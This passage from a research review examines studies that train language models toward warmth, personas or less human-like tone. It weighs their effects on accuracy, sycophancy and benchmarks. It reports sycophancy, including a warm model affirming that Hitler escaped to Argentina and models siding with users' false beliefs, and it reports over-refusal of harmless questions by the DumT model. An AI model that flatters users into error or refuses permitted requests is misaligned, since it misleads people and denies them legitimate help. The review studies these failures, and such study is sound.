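Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, trained in the opposite direction, on the grounds that a chatbot that sounds human may mislead people or encourage them to depend on it. Their measure, HumT, uses an old language model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a text is after "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is after "it said":

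$$\text{HumT}(s)=\log\frac{P(\text{he or she said } s)}{P(\text{it said } s)}.$$

"Hello!" has a HumT score above zero, and computer code has one below zero. In chatbot replies, HumT rose strongly with signs of social closeness (a correlation of 0.87) and moderately with warmth (0.45), so lowering it should also make a chatbot somewhat less warm. Across five sets of human preferences, the replies people preferred scored slightly lower than the ones they rejected.

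The training method, DumT, used 500 pairs in which the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score. The base model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the paper doesn't state beta. This study stands out for its control model, which had the same training on 500 pairs chosen at random from the same preference data, so any difference between the two models should come from the selection for tone. The control model also became less human-like, but DumT lowered the HumT score further.

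RewardBench measures how often a model ranks the better of two replies first. The original model scored 0.65, the control 0.68 and DumT 0.70. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance, but these scores are averages, and some of the results within them changed by very large amounts.

| Part of RewardBench | Original | Control | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, easy | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
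| Errors in mathematics | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, but DumT scored 0.12, so it ranked the better reply second about 88% of the time. The better replies in that part of the benchmark often open with phrases such as "Sure, I can help with that!", which DumT had learned to avoid. In the mathematics part, the word "I" occurs in 94% of the wrong solutions and almost none of the right ones, so a model that ranks replies containing "I" lower can score well without checking any mathematics. The benchmark therefore partly measures the tone that the training changed.

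The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the control model stayed at 0.74 while DumT fell to the level of guessing. Selecting pairs for a less human-like tone seems to have made the model favour refusals, even of harmless questions. Cheng and colleagues chose their final settings partly because that version did best on RewardBench, so its lead of 0.02 over the control probably overstates the improvement.

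In a separate study, users compared 500 pairs of replies from DumT and the original model. They preferred DumT's reply 40% of the time and the original's 36%, but the difference was not significant. Some found the original friendlier, while others objected to a chatbot claiming to be sorry. Both models gave similar advice on how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, and one rater preferred one reply because it didn't say "I'm so sorry". These users didn't see the control model's replies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tone from that of preference training in general.

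### Personas written by a stronger model

Maiya and colleagues trained three models to adopt 11 personas. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease", and put them in the system prompt of a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote the chosen replies. The model being trained wrote the rejected replies without any such instructions. The two replies in each pair therefore differed in which model wrote them as well as in whether they expressed the persona. OLMo 3 acquired its readiness to give way through this kind of difference between models.

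The loss used a beta of 0.1 and two of the extra restraints described earlier: a per-token KL penalty and a likelihood term with a weight of 0.1. After DPO, each model was trained further with SFT on 12,000 texts it had written itself, which were reflections on its character and conversations with a copy of itself.

The researchers tested how firmly the personas held by adding instructions, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. A separate classifier then tried to identify the persona from the reply. The trained personas generally persisted better than those created by a system prompt. In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model continued when the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the second stage.

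DPO can thus build a tone into a model more firmly than an instruction does, and SFT can strengthen it further. This is useful to a company that wants a consistent assistant, but may be less welcome to a user who has asked the assistant to stop using that tone.

Maiya and colleagues tested the general ability of models trained on three personas, using five multiple-choice benchmarks, and reported that the only notable losses came from a persona designed to mislead people. Their results also show a notable loss for another persona on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions.

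| TruthfulQA score | Original | Loving persona | Flourishing persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 45.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.4 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 46.6 | 44.5 |

The loving version of Qwen lost 7.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2 on each score, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Warmth is not an obvious explanation either, because the flourishing persona, whose description includes telling people hard truths, lost almost as much, and the loving version of Gemma gained 2.7 points. Something in the training evidently affected Qwen. It may have been the larger model's habits, the DPO stage or the SFT that followed, but the benchmarks compare only the start and end of the whole process, so we can't tell which. One of the 11 personas was openly sycophantic, but it was not among the three tested.

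*Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira, 2025), a Stanford student project, makes the opposite error and overstates the damage. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira had Gemma 3 12B write new chosen replies for UltraFeedback in authoritative, persuasive and sycophantic tones. They kept the original rejected replies, so the two replies in each pair also came from different writers. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on these pairs.

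The project's report describes accuracy falling from 0.78 after SFT to 0.30 for the authoritative model. Those figures are win rates, the share of the other five models that a model beats on average, and they can drop sharply when the underlying scores are close. On MMLU, the best and worst of the six models were only 1.8 points apart. Averaging the raw scores on the project's five accuracy tests gives a much smaller loss.

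| Model | MMLU | Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 47.8 | 33.2 | 51.4 |
| Persuasive | 47.0 | 29.8 | 51.2 |
| Sycophantic | 46.9 | 26.9 | 49.0 |
| Authoritative | 46.0 | 25.6 | 48.8 |

The students trained the three tone models for only 100 steps because longer training produced garbled text. They also lowered beta from 0.1 to 0.0075 to deal with this, which was an odd remedy. With their optimiser, as with AdamW, a lower beta hardly shrinks the early updates but lets each preference pair keep changing the model for longer.

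The replies changed far more than the scores. When asked how to apply a function to every element of a Python list, the sycophantic model gave the right function but surrounded it with praise, and its reply included "You're absolutely right" although the user had made no claim. The persuasive model's reply recommended a technical solution with "Trust me" and a claim to have used it countless times, but contained no code. In a small test of 50 prompts, a reward model scored the SFT model's replies above the original Qwen's 82% of the time, compared with 26% for the sycophantic model's replies.

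### A care assistant with higher accuracy scores

Only one of the seven studies reports that training for tone made a chatbot more accurate. Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy by Design*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions from people caring for relatives with dementia. Llama 3.1 8B's factual correctness, rated by a language model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.730 to 0.782 after DPO. The other two models also improved, and so did two further measures of factual agreement.

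The chosen and rejected replies in the 1,000 training pairs differed in more than tone. The prompt for the rejected reply specified complex terminology, a rude and cold tone, about 200 tokens, and a prescription of supplements or medication. The prompt for the chosen reply specified simple terminology, a friendly and sympathetic tone, about 100 tokens, and no prescriptions. Any of these differences could have affected the correctness score. A reply that never names a drug contains fewer claims that could be wrong, but it may also be less useful.

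The correctness measures compare each reply with a reference answer that a language model wrote from published sources. A short, plain reply may resemble that answer more closely even if its advice is no better. No clinician or carer checked the results.

The study's numbers also have problems. Llama's empathy score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 according to its text, but from 0.696 to 0.725 according to its table. For the other two models, the empathy scores are nearly identical to the correctness scores. One model goes from 0.522 to 0.720 on both, and the other goes from 0.706 to 0.755 on correctness and from 0.707 to 0.756 on empathy. Either somebody copied figures into the wrong table or the judge scored both qualities almost the same. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models became more empathetic, and weaker evidence that they became more accurate.

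### The studies side by side

The table gives results after DPO, except that the figures for general ability from Maiya and colleagues include their later SFT stage.

| Study | Models | What separated chosen from rejected | Beta | Judged trait | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotolar and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Real reply against one from an opposite-emotion dialogue | 0.05 | Distance from human empathy: 0.773 to 0.701 | MMLU steady; raters preferred the untrained model |
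| Çalık and Akkus | Three, 7B to 12B | Conversational against formal (10,884 pairs) | 0.1 | Voters found the trained model more human 80–90% of the time | Instruction-following down 3 to 9 points |
| Hasan and colleagues | Seven, 1B to 72B | Higher human-likeness score (7,175 pairs) | 0.1 | Win rate for seeming human: 53.6% to 61.8% | Emotional intelligence only |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Preferred and less human-like (500 pairs) | Not stated | Less human-like than the control | RewardBench: 0.65 to 0.70, with large changes inside the average |
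| Maiya and colleagues | Three, 4B to 8B | Larger model in character against untrained model | 0.1 | Persona identifiable in a second turn: F1 of 0.66 to 0.84 | TruthfulQA for the loving persona: between −7.3 and +2.7 points |
| Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira | Qwen2.5 0.5B | New reply in one of three tones against original rejected reply | 0.0075 | Obvious in the replies, but not scored | Five-test average down 0.2 to 2.6 points |
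| Umucu and colleagues | Three, 7B to 8B | Kind, simple and short against rude, technical and long (1,000 pairs) | Not stated | Empathy (Llama): 0.696 to 0.725 | Correctness (Llama): 0.730 to 0.782 |

Most of the betas are close to 0.1, but the studies still aren't comparable because they trained for different numbers of passes through the data. Çalık and Akkus made one pass, while Hasan and colleagues made ten. None of the seven studies varied beta systematically and reported the effect on both tone and accuracy, so a developer can't use them to determine which value preserves the most accuracy for a given change in tone.

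Only DumT had a control that received preference training without the tone criterion. For the other six, a change in ability might have come from the tone, the writer of the chosen replies, or further training itself.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

Several of these studies treat steady benchmark scores as evidence that the model is otherwise unchanged. But MMLU questions have four lettered options, and the software typically takes the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The model doesn't write a reply, so the score doesn't measure whether it would apologise or give bad advice after the apology.

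A multiple-choice version of the learner driver's question might offer five, ten, 20 or 28 working days, and a model could pick "ten" both before and after tone training. But suppose the learner writes, "I've been so low since I failed. At least my instructor says I can retake it in five days." A model that has learned to comfort people might reply that five days will fly by, even though it can still answer the multiple-choice question correctly. That question wouldn't reveal the problem because it leaves out the learner's feelings and the instructor's opinion.

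Advice can also get worse by omission. For example, the model that Tsai and Chen trained didn't recommend any test in its reply about burning feet. A multiple-choice score can't reflect this kind of omission, because the benchmark supplies all the possible answers.

Even on its own questions, a steady score can conceal change. If training turns $g$ wrong answers into right ones and $l$ right answers into wrong ones, out of $N$ questions, the score changes by

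$$\frac{g-l}{N}.$$

Zephyr's MMLU score fell by 0.4 points, which is about 64 of some 16,000 questions. The model could have lost 64 correct answers and gained none, or lost 1,064 and gained 1,000. In the second case, a good deal of its knowledge would have changed while the score barely changed.

The tone studies provide some direct evidence that benchmarks can disagree. The loving version of Qwen scored 74.4 on MMLU, slightly above the original's 74.1, but lost 7.3 points on TruthfulQA. The students' sycophantic model lost less than a point on MMLU but became annoying to talk to. Outside tone training, OLMo 3's MMLU score likewise did not reflect its new tendency to give way.

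Testing for such changes requires conversations. *FIGS* (2026) uses multi-turn conversations and scores sycophancy separately from failures to offer empathy where it fits, because fixing one can worsen the other. On a subset of 200 scenarios with four commercial assistants, prompts that asked for accuracy reduced sycophancy by 22 to 65 points. But two of the assistants then failed more often on the scenarios that called for empathy, even when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth. Running a test like this before and after DPO would show whether a warmer model had also become more sycophantic, and whether fixing that had made it cold again.

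A limited search found no 2026 study that used DPO to make a chatbot warmer and then tested its factual accuracy or sycophancy. The closest match was *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), whose experiments changed warmth through prompting, SFT and reinforcement learning.

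## Whether warmth itself costs accuracy

The main experiments on whether warmth makes a chatbot less accurate use SFT, prompting or reinforcement learning, not DPO, and researchers disagree about what they show. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in October with *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They attribute the drop in accuracy to a mismatch between the training data and the tests, because their models often lost as much accuracy when trained on similar conversations with no change of tone.

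### Five models and their warmer versions

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing their content. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", give reassurance and validate the user's feelings. It also had to leave out emojis and most greetings and add little to the length. These limits avoid some of the accidental differences in OpenAI's brand-voice pairs.

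The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. After two training passes over the rewritten conversations, they answered questions in free-form text, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Test | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
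| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35% on these tests. After controlling for model and test, Ibrahim and colleagues found an average increase in error rate of 7.43 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular combinations of model, test and wording, because no test's average reaches 10.

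*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the University of Oxford's press release about the study, gives an example. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, an original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version replied, "Many believe that Adolf Hitler did indeed escape from Berlin in 1945", and cited declassified documents.

The gap in error rate between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher on the plain questions, so only about 4 of those 11 points are extra agreement with the user. The gap was largest, at 12.1 points, when a question included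 both an emotional statement and a false belief. Our learner driver's message includes both, since it mentions feeling low and being able to retake the test in five days.

Scores on standard benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU) and maths (GSM8K) hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

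### The cold control

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five on cold replies, which GPT-4o made by removing the warmth from the warm versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

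The paper concludes that changes related to warmth probably explain the errors, but acknowledges that the warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. The University of Oxford summarised this less cautiously as "Warmth itself is the cause".

The warm and cold versions also differ in other ways. The instructions for the cold version called for concise, direct replies that focus on information. Training on such replies may teach a model to get to the point, which could hide some damage from the training itself. Llama 70B became more accurate after cold training, so the cold replies were not simply neutral. The cold version of GPT-4o was also trained at a lower learning rate than the warm one, because cold training was less stable. Llama 8B and Mistral Small, the two smallest open models, had no cold version.

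Ibrahim and colleagues also tested putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training the models. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with training. But when the user stated a false belief, Qwen still lost up to 14 points and Llama 70B up to 12.

### Training on unchanged replies

A neutral control would let us divide the damage into two parts. Write $E$ for a model's error rate:

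$$E_{\text{warm}}-E_{\text{original}}=\underbrace{(E_{\text{neutral}}-E_{\text{original}})}_{\text{effect of the training}}+\underbrace{(E_{\text{warm}}-E_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{effect of the warmth}}.$$

Shi and colleagues came close to this. They prepared 15,870 ShareGPT conversations in three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one used the warmth instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues, and one, called adaptive, varied the tone with the request. Adaptive replies were direct on facts and code, firm when correcting the user, professional on medical, legal and safety questions, and warm on personal ones. They then used SFT to train three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

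| Test | Untrained | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 39% | 25% | 41% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% | 68% |
| TriviaQA | 66% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| MedQA | 59% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Resisting the user's opinion | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Empathy in counselling (1–5) | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |

On TruthfulQA, training on the original replies lowered the score by 9 points, and warmth lowered it no further. On TriviaQA, training on the original replies lowered the score by 2 points, and warmth lowered it by another 4. In maths, training on the original replies lowered accuracy a lot, but training on the warm replies didn't lower it.

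The full study has ten tests besides the one for empathy, which makes 30 comparisons across the three models. The version trained on original replies scored lower than the warm version in 16 of them and higher in 11. Most of that difference comes from DeepSeek, where the version trained on original replies did worse on eight tests and the warm version on only one. For Llama, the warm version did worse on six tests and the other version on three, often by a single point.

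We can't tell how much damage warmth did by comparing a warm model with its untrained original. Shi and colleagues suggest that training on ShareGPT makes a model worse at the tests because ShareGPT consists of long, varied conversations, while the tests mostly ask single factual or reasoning questions.

Their control also has a weakness. ChatGPT wrote the original replies, while the warm and adaptive versions are rewrites. Whichever model did the rewriting may have tidied the reasoning or corrected mistakes, which could explain why warm replies did so much better than the originals in maths. A neutral rewrite by the rewriting model would have been a fairer comparison.

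### Why the two controls disagree

The cold control suggests that training on these conversations does almost no harm, while the control with original replies suggests that it does a lot. Both could be right, because the experiments differ in several ways.

One difference is model size, since the cold models were Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues trained nothing larger than 8 billion parameters. Training may damage small models more easily, which is consistent with the 8.6 points Llama 8B lost on MMLU in the *Nature* study. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both training experiments, but it had no cold version.

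Shi and colleagues also trained their models on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and at twice the learning rate, which gave the models more opportunity to forget other things.

The tests also differ. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, so their models never had to write replies in which reassurance might obscure an error. The models may also have had instructions not to be warm. On ten of the 11 tests, the untrained Llama's scores match those it got with a system prompt that ruled out emotional language, so the trained versions probably had that prompt too. The prompt can't have cancelled the training altogether, since the warm Llama still scored 4.28 for empathy.

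Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so neither damage from training nor a mismatch in training data can explain a drop in accuracy. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama, with no further training, the warmth prompt from the *Nature* study, its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58% and its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. But the same prompt raised its maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because longer instructions helped it to organise its work. GPT-4o mini's maths score instead fell from 91.5% to 84.6%, and its TriviaQA score fell by 11 points.

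The comparison is somewhat biased against warmth because the baseline prompt included an instruction to focus on accuracy and the warm prompt didn't. With a prompt for warmth on emotional topics and directness on factual ones, GPT-4o mini stayed at 90.4% in maths and its TriviaQA score rose slightly. This suggests developers can avoid much of the loss in accuracy by limiting where the warmth applies, at least with a capable model.

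### Data closer to the tests

To test their explanation, Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, including maths, logic, medicine and conversations with mistaken users. GPT-4o wrote one set of replies that were warm throughout and another with an adaptive tone. Training on the warm set lowered Llama's maths score by 1 point but did not lower its TruthfulQA or TriviaQA scores. It raised the model's empathy score from 3.47 to 3.61.

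The training examples did not come from TruthfulQA or TriviaQA, so practice on those tests can't explain why the scores held up. The smaller amount of data might explain it, because these models were trained on less than a third as many examples as those in the ShareGPT experiment. Shi and colleagues changed both the kind and the amount of data at once, so we can't tell which change helped.

One test, MASK, goes against their conclusion. It pressures a model to state something false, for example by asking for an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax. MASK draws on the same source as the disinformation prompts in the *Nature* study. The table gives the share of honest replies.

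| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| ShareGPT, original replies | 34% | 63% | 42% |
| ShareGPT, warm | 42% | 65% | 57% |
| ShareGPT, adaptive | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| Closer to the tests, warm | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Closer to the tests, adaptive | 42% | 51% | 62% |

When the data was closer to the tests, uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models. On the same prompts, adaptive tone lowered it less in two models and raised it by 20 points in Qwen. MASK has only 125 prompts, so the 7-point gap between the two DeepSeek versions could be chance, but the gaps of 15 points for Llama and 29 for Qwen are probably real. Tone made a difference even though the mismatch between data and tests was supposed to be small.

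Warmth may not have caused the harm. The adaptive data included firm corrections of mistaken users, which may have taught honesty directly. GPT-4o also wrote each set from scratch instead of rewriting fixed answers, so the warm replies may have been more agreeable in content as well as tone. This part of the study has no neutral version for comparison, so it can't distinguish harm caused by warmth from a benefit of firmness. The ShareGPT experiment does have a neutral version, and training on warm replies left all three models more honest than training on the original replies did.

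Adaptive tone raised Llama's rate of resisting the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%, so it still sided with the user nine times out of ten. It also lowered Llama's programming score by 11 points. The abstract's statement that "Warmth is not the root cause" is therefore too strong. The evidence better supports the paper's discussion of the ShareGPT results, which attributes the damage to both the data and the tone.

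Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate statements to 1,664 questions and gave them to two of the untrained models and to the versions trained on the smaller set. The emotional statements lowered the untrained Llama's medical reasoning score by 14 points, partly because the model sometimes recommended crisis support instead of answering. They lowered the warm Llama's score by only 4 points. In the *Nature* study, by contrast, sadness reduced the warm models' accuracy most.

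A small test with reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on emotional conversations, with a reward mainly for empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its maths score stayed the same, but its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. The MASK drop could easily be chance. They did only one run, without a control for the reward, and the training data were again unlike the tests, so both explanations fit.

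### Measuring warmth and empathy

The *Nature* study measured warmth with SocioT Warmth, a metric by Cheng and colleagues, so if the metric is wrong, the study might not have been about warmth. The metric works like their HumT measure but with different speakers. It uses GPT-2 to calculate how likely the first 300 characters of a text are when introduced as the words of a friend, lover, mentor or idol, compared with those of a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator. Cheng and colleagues had four annotators label texts as warm or cold. The annotators agreed moderately well, and the texts they called warm scored higher on average.

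Shi and colleagues used a different task to test whether the metric could identify the more empathetic of two replies to the same question. They checked its choices against human ratings of each reply.

| Judge | Empathetic or detached, similar length | Empathetic or short and neutral | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocioT Warmth | 51% | 12% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 99% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | Almost 100% | 80% |
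| Classifier trained by Shi and colleagues | 61% | 91% | 76% |

The low overall figure of 31% comes mostly from the second column, where the metric nearly always scored the short, neutral reply higher. Shi and colleagues found the same bias in isolated phrases, where "OK." scored 0.153 while three clauses of sympathy and an offer to listen scored 0.091. On replies of similar length, no judge did well, and the metric did about 10 points worse than the best judge.

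This bias probably had little effect on the *Nature* study. The replies there averaged over 700 characters and the metric uses only the first 300, so the texts being compared were usually the same length. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people confirm that the trained models sounded warmer, whereas the human raters in the other study judged empathy, not warmth. The metric still measures poorly how much warmer one model is than another, so we can't use it to estimate how many errors a given amount of warmth causes.

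### Warmth without agreement

GPT-4o was instructed to validate people's feelings when it wrote the warm rewrites. A model trained on them might start to validate people's beliefs too. If so, the loss of accuracy would come from one part of the warmth, which developers might be able to remove.

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy by steering, which means pushing a model's internal state in a chosen direction while it runs. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap. Adding warmth raised the warmth score from 61.5 to 66 and left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5 compared with 85. This is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise.

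The reverse test, steering against sycophancy, is more informative. It lowered sycophancy to 46 but also cut warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. When Ogasawara and colleagues removed the overlap between the two directions and added warmth back, warmth rose to 43 with sycophancy at 51.5. The two traits can be partly separated in this old model, but making it less sycophantic still made it colder.

Warmth training can also make models easier to trick into producing harmful content, but training on warm, calming replies to difficult users reduces that risk while keeping the warmth.

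### What changes with preference pairs

In DPO, unlike SFT, whatever the chosen and rejected replies share partly cancels, including subject matter and format. So if the errors come from a mismatch between training data and tests, DPO on pairs with matched content should do less damage than SFT. If they come from something in the warm style, that part doesn't cancel, and DPO may exaggerate it as it exaggerated length and bold headings. Nobody has tested these predictions.

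The earlier formula for pairs with two writers shows how DPO could make the problem worse. Suppose a warm writer leaves a user's mistake uncorrected 6% of the time, while a neutral writer and the reference model do so 3% of the time. If the training data reflect these rates, perfect SFT on the warm replies gives a model that misses 6% of mistakes. With the warm replies chosen and the neutral ones rejected, DPO's best policy misses

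$$\frac{0.03\,(0.06/0.03)^{1/\beta}}{0.03\,(0.06/0.03)^{1/\beta}+0.97\,(0.94/0.97)^{1/\beta}}$$

of them. That is 6% at a beta of 1, 12% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. Real training stops far short of this optimum, so the last figure is not a forecast. It does show that a few bad examples can matter more in DPO than in SFT, and that a low beta increases the risk.

A developer with the data from the *Nature* study might use the cold version of each warm reply as the rejected reply. DPO would then push the model away from a concise, direct style, even though the models trained on that style made the fewest errors. Using a neutral reply as the rejected one seems safer.

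Human labels may themselves teach a model to agree somewhat more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the replies people prefer are slightly more validating on average, but the biggest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. Preference pairs with no visible agreement can also pass on sycophancy, as OLMo 3's did.

The reference model offers limited protection against lost accuracy, since a KL penalty doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from any other change in wording. The reinforcement learning run used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA still fell. The steady benchmark scores in several DPO tone studies aren't very reassuring either, because most of the models in the *Nature* study kept their MMLU scores while making more errors in conversation.

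### An experiment that could settle it

To find out what DPO does, researchers would need neutral, warm and cold replies with the same content. One model could write a neutral answer to each prompt, then rewrite it as a warm version, a cold version and a reworded neutral version. Using one model avoids differences between models, but the rewriting instructions would still differ. People would check that the rewrites kept the facts and corrections, and the researchers would match the replies for length.

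One model would learn to prefer warm replies over neutral ones, and another would learn to prefer cold replies over neutral ones. A third would train on pairs of neutral replies with random labels, like Pandey's control models. Supervised fine-tuning on each kind of reply would connect the results to the existing studies. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Training | If data mismatch does the damage | If warmth does | If any strong change of style does |
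|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on neutral replies | More errors | No change | No change |
| DPO, random labels | Slightly more errors | No change | No change |
| DPO, warm preferred | Slightly more errors | More errors | More errors |
| DPO, cold preferred | Slightly more errors | No change or fewer errors | More errors |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B would be good models to test, because the first appears in both studies and the second has a cold version for comparison. Testing four values of beta between 0.03 and 1 with three sets of preference pairs, two models and three random seeds would take 72 DPO runs.

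A lower beta usually produces a model that is warmer as well as less tied to the reference model, so comparing models at the same beta would be misleading. Researchers should save copies of each model throughout training, have people rate how warm each copy sounds, and compare error rates between copies that sound equally warm. They could then see whether a high beta preserves accuracy or only reduces warmth.

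The tests should ask for written answers to prompts with and without a sad remark and a false belief. With 1,500 questions and an error rate near 20%, a difference of less than about 3 percentage points between two models could be chance. The judge also has to distinguish tone from content. The instructions Blank and colleagues gave their judge would work here, since under them praise or a warm tone counts as agreement only if the reply endorses the user's belief.

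Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. The experiment could test this by adding preference pairs that favour a warm correction over an equally warm reply that accepts the mistake. If this removed the extra errors and the model still sounded as warm, developers could change the training examples instead of reducing warmth.
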